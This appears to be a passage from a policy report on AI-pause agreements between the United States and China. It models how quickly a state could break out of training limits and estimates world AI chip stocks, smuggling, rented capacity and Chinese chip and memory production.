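Gan finds a similar effect in a model of two countries that agree to stop improving their AI systems. The follower begins six months behind the leader, and computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its original lag because it learns partly from the leader's work and has less left to copy as the gap closes. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year of compliance,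 and 5.7 months after two years. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research would need 4.4 months if it resumed on the first day.

For two countries with equal abilities, Gan derives a formula for how long a fixed amount of research would take if one of them broke the pause:

τ = (1 / γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γ × Δ) − 1) × e^(−γ × d))

Here τ is the number of months the research would take, d is the number of months since the pause began, and Δ is the number of months the same research would have taken at the start. γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year in the model, more slowly than computing power. Research that would have taken 12 months on the first day takes 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. The numbers are illustrative. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,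 and Gan does not present them as estimates of what the United States or China could do.

That scenario, called Plan A, would make the problem worse because the United States and China would deliberately build up enormous amounts of computing power while pausing software progress. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* acknowledged that the extra computing power could help researchers make AI safer, but warned that it would also greatly accelerate AI progress if the deal broke down. An agreement that begins with a comfortable breakout time would therefore need either limits on new chips or faster detection and response over time.

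### Differences from nuclear breakout

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. In this analogy, training corresponds to enrichment and a trained model to enriched uranium. The paper calls the analogy imperfect, and the imperfections affect the calculation of breakout time.

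A state can start from a saved model instead of from nothing, just as it can start from part-enriched uranium, but the model can save it a much smaller share of the work. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes 64% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, while training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP takes only 1% of the computation of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. A state can feed many batches of part-enriched uranium into the same centrifuges, but it cannot easily combine many such models into one large one.

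The comparison works better when an existing model needs only a little more training to become dangerous. This is why Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. By the basic formula, State A could do that much computation in about half a minute, so its breakout time would depend almost entirely on preparation. A state could also prepare by stopping a large run just before it finished. If State A had secretly completed 9×10²⁶ FLOP of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, it would need only eight more hours of computing.

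Models are also much easier to copy than uranium. Sastry and colleagues note that information about weapon designs has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb, because it still needed the material. But published model weights, the numbers that training produces, let someone with moderate expertise skip most of the computation. A state that stole the weights of a rival's prohibited model would not need to do a training run, so the number of chips it owned would be of little use in estimating its breakout time.

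Inspectors also have less physical evidence to work with. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which helps officials find them at borders and check what a plant has been doing, but AI chips emit nothing comparable. Sastry and colleagues see an advantage in the chip supply chain, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That may help governments count new chips, but it will not help them estimate how quickly a state could use the chips it already has.

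### A proposal for two to three years

A proposal posted on an online forum in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base the limits in an AI pause on breakout time, as the Iran agreement did for uranium. Negotiators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out biological attacks. They would set the limits so that this took at least two to three years.

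The period is so long mainly because AI models help researchers build better ones. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model might therefore take much less time than the fifth before it. A permitted model could be safe and still leave too little time to stop someone from building a dangerous successor. The three-year target also allows for large errors in the estimate. The true figure will hopefully be at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react. If negotiators aimed for one year, the true figure might be four months.

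Under the proposal, governments could lengthen breakout time by limiting chips or by destroying the weights of the strongest models, so that everyone had to start from weaker ones. The proposal favors destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Permitting stronger models would require a lower limit on chips. The limits could also tighten over time, for instance if someone leaked a more efficient training method or published the weights of a model above the permitted level.

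It is sensible to start from the time governments need, but hard to turn two years into limits that inspectors can check. With the values of r and p used above and no new chips, a two-year breakout time leaves 640 days for computing. If the dangerous model needs 10²⁹ FLOP, a state could keep about 5.2 million H100-equivalents, so State A would have to give up about half of its chips and State B none. If the model needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a state could keep only about 52,000, so State A would lose more than 99% of its chips and State B about 97%. With such different interests, the two governments would have good reason to argue about C, and neither could prove its estimate.

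The margin for error also looks too small. Planning for a breakout time of three years to get at least one protects against an estimate that is three times too long. If C falls threefold each year, a single year of algorithmic progress could use up that margin.

Destroying models would not be enough on its own either. According to the proposal, AI that fully improves itself is one to two years away at the current pace, and the best models with published weights are six to eight months behind the leaders. Since nobody can recall published weights, destroying every stronger model would add about six to eight months if progress then resumed at the same pace. The total would be between a year and a half and a little under three years, so reaching two years with any confidence would also require substantial limits on chips. Inspectors would also have trouble confirming the destruction, because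 a copy of a model's weights can fit on a few storage drives.

The proposal also overstates one contrast between AI and uranium. It argues that progress in AI speeds up further progress, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. That is true of uranium already enriched to weapons grade, but a stock of part-enriched uranium does shorten the remaining work. An AI agreement modeled on the one with Iran would have to limit both the models a state may keep and the chips it could use to train them further.

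## Installed chips: how many exist, who holds them and how many could be turned to training

The formula for breakout time needs a value for N, the number of chips a state could put into a prohibited run. Researchers have estimated how many AI chips exist and who owns them. These estimates are only a starting point for N, partly because some of the chips are in countries that could cut off users' access to them.

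### The world stock

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Few of them disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch estimates the number largely from revenue. For example, Nvidia's computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide that revenue among chip models, then calculates the number of chips from estimated prices.

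Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, and its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. For most chips, this gives about the same ratio as the 16-bit speeds in the earlier examples.

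The 20 million includes chips that were not yet running. If chips take three months to reach a data center and go into service, about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025. If they take six months, about 12 million were.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have increased about 2.5-fold each year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world stock tripled in 2025, so designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they sell 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. Because that figure is an extrapolation and most estimates by owner or country stop at the end of 2025, the comparisons below use the stock at that date, 20 million.

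### Owners and locations

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies.

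Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the developer that uses them. Its figure for China covers companies based there and does not imply government ownership. In both countries, a government planning a breakout would depend mainly on hardware owned by private companies.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate where AI computing capacity is located. It reports that 72% of the capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Applying these shares to the stock at the end of 2025 gives 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China.

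### Why the estimates for China differ

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the world stock. This share is higher than Epoch's 5% because it includes every chip that Chinese companies can use.

| Source of chips | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | In Epoch's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
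| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei's only |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | No |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The two sources give similar figures for the chips they both count. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, just under 6% of the world stock. ChinaTalk took many of these numbers from Epoch, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Chips from other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, add about 200,000. Smuggled and rented chips account for nearly all of the remaining difference.

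ChinaTalk also made an estimate from the demand side by adding up the computing power that China's AI models and services would need. The two methods gave a range of about 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly accidental, because the largest inference category in the demand estimate rests on a guess that Chinese businesses use AI models through paid interfaces at about 40% of the American level. ChinaTalk acknowledges that companies in both countries disclose little about such use.

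A reader's comment below the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech claiming 1.59 million petaFLOP/s of AI computing power by the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

China's legal imports could rise sharply under a US rule of January 2026 that lets companies apply for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 there. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. ChinaTalk counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent, so the full million would roughly triple China's legally imported stock. ChinaTalk's total excludes these H200s because the orders were unconfirmed.

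### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling depend on how much of it investigators miss. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

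Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one from export-side evidence and one from the Chinese market. The first starts with indictments and press reports about diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts allegations that might be false or overstated and assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives roughly 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market sellers by the volume each handled, then allows for buyers who avoid such sellers, which gives about 700,000.

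The weakest part of the method is the assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. New cases can also change the results a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's total is lower than Epoch's mainly because ChinaTalk assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation.

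Trade statistics offer a partial check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Evidence on individual shipments is much more limited. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, documented 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, but it examined only six months of records and counted only chips named in the documents.

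If Epoch's range for smuggling replaces ChinaTalk's estimate, the total inside China is between about 1.7 million and 3 million H100-equivalents. The median gives 2 million, the same as the figure derived from Epoch's location data. Owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them from inspectors, so an official declaration might omit many of them.

### Chips rented abroad

More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. Their number is very uncertain. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end more likely.

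China could lose these chips early in a breakout. US export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent them, but the US government could change those rules. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Because Oracle is an American company, the US government could order it to cut off ByteDance's access. Host governments could disconnect the power to clusters that Chinese companies own outright, or seize the equipment.

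Such an order might take time to carry out. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Otherwise, American officials might not know which accounts to close, particularly at smaller cloud companies in Southeast Asia. A Chinese developer could also train on rented chips before the government announced it was leaving the agreement, then copy the partly trained model home.

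ChinaTalk doubts that chips rented abroad are very useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader objected that distance should not prevent training and that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The objection seems right for a run that stays within one foreign data center, where the chips mostly exchange data with each other. Distance would matter much more if a developer combined foreign and Chinese clusters in a single run.

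If China lost access to the chips it rents, the United States would also benefit, because the owners could use the chips or rent them to someone else. A comparison of breakout times should therefore exclude rented chips from China's total and consider adding the American-owned ones to the US total.

### American-owned chips on foreign soil

American companies face a similar risk abroad. Epoch says the large US cloud companies fairly commonly build data centers in other countries, but its ownership data do not include the chips' locations. Its location data give a rough upper limit on the number of American-owned chips abroad. If 72% of capacity is in the United States and 10% is in China, about 18% is elsewhere, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. American companies must own fewer than that, because the total also includes chips owned by local or Chinese companies.

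Washington has legal authority over the American owners of a data center abroad, but the host government controls the site. A host that opposed an American breakout, or feared retaliation from China, could shut the data center down. If each country lost all its capacity abroad, the United States would still have about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at home, while China would lose about 36% of the capacity in ChinaTalk's count. Foreign governments could therefore affect China's breakout time much more than America's.

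### Moving chips from customers to training

Most AI chips are not training large models at any given time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading American developers used in December 2025, including rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
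| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, less than a third of all chips sold. Much of the rest were used to run smaller developers' models, serve cloud customers or select the posts and advertisements shown on social media.

OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, close to the split Gan assumed in his model. The research half would be easier to use in a breakout. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a large run would mainly displace experiments. At the rate used earlier, half of OpenAI's chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 38 days, and all of them could in 19.

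Moving the other half to training would be harder because cloud companies control some of the chips that run developers' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic may be unable to move this capacity to research, and including or excluding it changes estimates of their total capacity by 10–25%. A government could order the cloud companies to cooperate, which a developer could not do alone.

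A cluster built for training can serve customers and later return to training, but one built only for inference may need a faster network before it can be used for training. Companies can quickly transfer the use of large sites by contract. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips at different sites are harder to combine in one training run. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the leading American developers can use more chips in one run without linking distant sites. The known Chinese sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 at another. Epoch puts the Horinger site at 7%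 of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. At the usual rate, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four weeks, while the Ulanqab site would need about nine months.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US export rules tightened in 2023. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but unusually fast memory, which suits it to inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the total. The H20s could still help in a breakout by running inference for customers, which would free faster chips for training.

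Newer chips have improved more for inference than for arithmetic. Epoch found that over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer that moves an average H100-equivalent from inference to training therefore loses about 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents as it would have a year earlier. But it also needs fewer chips to serve the same number of customers, so it could move more of them to training if demand did not grow.

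Software is a bigger obstacle for China. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no current plan to train on them. But training on Chinese chips is possible at a higher cost. VNET, the company behind the Ulanqab site, says the site handles work related to training, and Epoch thinks the site runs on Huawei chips.

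Smuggled Nvidia chips avoid the software problem, but Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers could. Many smuggled chips also reached China in orders of a few hundred, so a government would have to find and gather them before using them in a large training run.

Finally, few chips are idle. OpenAI's products have around one billion users, and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A government could free chips for training by rationing AI services instead of ending them, but even rationing would be expensive if the training run were long.

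The table below shows how long different parts of the stock would take to complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP at the rate given earlier, 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day. It leaves out preparation time and treats every chip as equally useful for training.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All chips available to China, including rented ones | 2.8 million | 119 days |
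| Chips inside China | 1.8 million | 185 days |
| Chips inside China, without smuggled ones | 1.4 million | 238 days |
| All chips in the United States | 14.4 million | 23 days |
| All chips at the five American developers | 6.1 million | 55 days |
| Half of those chips | 3.1 million | 108 days |

If all five developers divided their chips as OpenAI did, their research chips could finish a training run slightly sooner than all the chips available to China, without interrupting service to customers. But those research chips belong to competing companies and include Nvidia, Google and Amazon designs, which would be hard to combine in one run. China's chips are also of many types, so the table probably overstates how quickly either country could finish.

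### Failure and ageing

These totals count all chips sold. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and Epoch does not subtract retired chips because it expects the effect to be small while sales are growing so fast. Epoch notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifetime is disputed.

If an agreement stopped the production of new chips, failures would begin to reduce the stock. Suppose a constant share f of the chips fails each year. A stock that starts at N₀ will then be, after t years:

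N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f)ᵗ

After three years, 86% of the chips would remain if 5% failed each year, 73% if 10% failed and 51% if 20% failed. These failure rates are assumptions, and the true rate would depend on how hard operators ran the chips and whether they could get spare parts. China's stock might shrink faster because Nvidia does not service smuggled chips.

Chips might instead wear out at about the same age, in which case the stock would shrink slowly at first and then quickly, because most of it was new. At the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old and about a quarter was between one and two years old. If production had stopped then and every chip lasted exactly five years, 91% of the stock would remain at the end of 2028, 67% at the end of 2029 and none at the end of 2030. An agreement that relied on ageing to reduce the stock would therefore have little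 effect in its first few years.

Better algorithms could more than make up for chip failures. If 10% of chips failed each year, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would fall to about 1.3 million after three years, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 254 days instead of 185. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for the same model threefold each year, the run would take about nine days.

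Obsolete chips, unlike failed ones, still work. Operators replace them mainly because new chips do more with the same electricity. By Epoch's figures for server power, a kilowatt can run about 0.4 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's A100s, which date from 2020, or about 1.4 H100-equivalents of its Blackwell chips. A company short of electricity would therefore replace its A100s long before they failed. Unless an agreement required their destruction, the company could store them, much as Iran stored its surplus centrifuges. A government with enough electricity could later bring them back into use.

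## Chip factories, stored components and data centers: how fast a state could add computing power

A state that breaks out of a training cap starts with the chips it has already installed, but it can add more during a long training run. The number depends on its access to chip factories, its stored parts and the electricity available to run new chips.

### From wafer to working server

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight memory stacks. A chip factory, or fab, makes many logic dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other factories make memory dies on separate wafers and stack them. A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a layer of dense wiring.

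Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory has to arrive before packaging begins. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it.

A finished chip still has to go into a server, and the server into a data center. If that takes three to six months, as in the earlier estimates of working chips, a wafer started on the day of a breakout would add computing power seven to eleven months later. Large systems can take longer. Nvidia had manufacturing trouble with racks of 72 Blackwell chips, and Huawei plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips.

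In the worked example, State A finished a run of 10²⁸ FLOP 123 days after deciding to break out. Chips from wafers started after the decision would have arrived too late, so the only new chips available would have been those already on the production line or on their way to a data center.

That pipeline can be large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. If production is steady through the year, 16 weeks of output is about 7.1 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 270,000 for Huawei.

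### Orders, conversions and new factories

To get more chips than are already in the pipeline, a state can order them from existing production lines, convert lines that make other products, or build new factories. The times below exclude installation in a data center.

| Way to add chips | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Package logic dies and memory already in storage | 2 months |
| Make chips from new wafers on an existing line | 4–5 months |
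| Convert a line from another product | Depends on the change |
| Build a fab and raise it to full output | 3–5 years |
| Develop a new manufacturing process as well | 5–7 years |

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, according to C.C. Wei, chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. The industry website SemiWiki quoted his remarks. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years.

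A factory begun on the first day of a breakout would therefore help only with State B's longest run in the worked example. Factories begun years earlier could be ready in time for other runs. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC expects volume production at a new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona fab in the second half, and at one in Japan in 2028. All three will use its 3-nanometer (nm) process. Labels like "3 nm" name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.

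Converting an existing production line can be much faster than building a new one, but the speed depends on how similar the old and new products are. A line that makes phone processors can switch to AI chips fairly easily if both use the same process. Changing the process is a larger step, which TSMC is taking by converting tools from 5 nm to 3 nm production. A line for ordinary memory needs extra equipment to make HBM, because the memory dies have to be connected vertically.

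Packaging capacity has grown faster than a three-to-five-year building time would suggest. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method used in leading AI chips, rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A state short only of packaging might end the shortage within a year or two.

### Why spare logic capacity is not enough

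A chip needs logic, memory and packaging together, so the scarcest of the three limits output. If each chip uses l units of logic, m of memory and k of packaging, and a state can obtain L, M and K units a month, its monthly output is at most:

chips = min(L / l, M / m, K / k)

In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic output, according to Epoch AI. If they had taken all the remaining logic output, they could have made about eight times as many logic dies. But the remaining packaging and memory would have let them finish at most about 11% more chips, so the other dies would have gone into storage.

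Apple and Qualcomm buy much of the remaining logic capacity for phones and other devices, and Epoch AI warns against treating the share that AI designers did not use as idle. A government or a rich AI company could outbid those buyers, and a government could also order a factory to drop them. Memory and packaging plants serve AI almost exclusively, so they have few other customers to displace.

The scarcest part of the AI chip supply chain has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, and that HBM then became scarcer. By late 2025 the four designers used only 80–85% of packaging but nearly all the HBM. All three major HBM makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through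 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit as AI chips move to 3 nm.

Chip designers can ease a memory shortage by using less memory per chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, said in 2026 that some customers had asked for shorter stacks because the same capacity could produce more of them. A government trying to add computing power quickly could do the same and accept slower training.

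### Stored dies and memory

A state can make up for an uneven supply of parts by storing them. If it has plenty of logic capacity but little memory, it can make logic dies early and keep them until memory arrives. Once it has stored both, only packaging remains, which cuts the time to a finished chip from four or five months to about two.

Huawei has already stockpiled chip components on a large scale. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Chinese companies also acquired 13 million HBM stacks. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies and eight stacks, so the dies were enough for about 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million, before packaging losses. At roughly 0.8 H100-equivalents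 per chip, a rate implied by Epoch's totals, the dies could supply almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, all chips in China at the end of 2025, including some made from these parts, amounted to an estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the memory arrived quickly. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. That month Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910C chips and worth roughly $1.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. States that announce a limit on chips or parts long before it takes effect could expect a similar rush.

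Probably little of this stock remains. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the Taiwanese dies to run out within nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stored memory for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs (about 220,000 H100-equivalents) and would use it all during the year. Both are outside estimates of a secret inventory that Huawei has good reason to understate.

Stored memory can also become obsolete. Huawei's stored stacks hold 16 GB each, but the Ascend 950DT, a newer chip planned for late 2026, needs faster 24 GB stacks. Huawei can therefore use the old memory only in an older design, for which it also needs matching dies.

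Chinese companies have also stockpiled manufacturing equipment. Patel and colleagues report that when the United States tightens its export controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or never, which gives buyers time to order years' worth of tools. Stored tools could shorten a long breakout, because a state under embargo might still be able to equip a finished building, but they would not shorten a breakout of a few months.

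### What China can make

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the only Chinese company that mass-produces logic chips on a 7 nm-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. US and allied controls on equipment have kept it from making denser chips at scale. Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity at 7 nm and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative.

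A later report gives a much lower starting point. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Nikkei also reported a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Output can be lower than capacity, and the two sources may define advanced chips differently, but neither clearly explains such a large gap.

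Even the lower figure would probably cover Huawei's needs. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950 series chips in 2026, each with two dies of roughly 400 square millimeters. Assuming a wafer holds 150 such dies and 30% of them work, Huawei needs about 4,000 wafers a month. But other customers want the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design ability. SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so a surge in AI chip production would have to displace other products.

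Huawei could give up some of its phone processors. Oppo and Xiaomi, two other Chinese phone makers, have their processors made at TSMC, so China would not run out of phones as long as they kept that access.

Memory is a tighter limit. China's largest maker of ordinary memory, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has three fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, but it has much less capacity for HBM. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028.

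CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by the end of 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20–30% of its chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). At those yields, CXMT needs about two to three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips. Another Chinese company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since February 2024, but nobody had confirmed production there by November 2026.

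The mix of chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 reflects the memory shortage. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for total output and the speed of each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stored or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
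| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The total is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output, or at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty range. Huawei could not sustain that total in a breakout, because without stored and smuggled memory its output would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Three-quarters of that computing power would come from the 950PR, a chip Huawei designed for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. The chip's slow memory would limit its performance in other work.

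Epoch's estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Tom's Hardware also describes the memory on a card built around the 950PR as HBM, whereas Epoch thinks the chip uses slower memory. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but has not named the maker.

China could add computing power faster by importing chips than by making them. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that importing three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. But the United States could stop those sales as soon as it detected a breakout, so China could rely only on imports that had already been delivered.

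### The case for faster Chinese growth

Low estimates of Chinese production have been wrong before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire assumed a deliberately aggressive 800,000 for Huawei alone, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. But that output depended heavily on foreign dies and memory, so it is weak evidence of how fast Chinese factories can grow.

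Huawei has also found ways around shortages. Patel and colleagues predicted that it could not make even one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch estimates 1.5 million, about half of which use lower-bandwidth memory instead. SemiAnalysis had judged that substitute unsuitable for leading language models. That judgment may still hold for many uses, but a state trying to finish one large training run might accept the loss of efficiency.

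The same analysis makes a strong case that China's output could jump once it has enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With plentiful HBM, Chinese logic factories could have supported more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Once CXMT has the tools to convert its lines, it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half its wafer capacity. China may need to fix only this one part of the supply chain, while a country with shortages throughout the chain would need years to expand.

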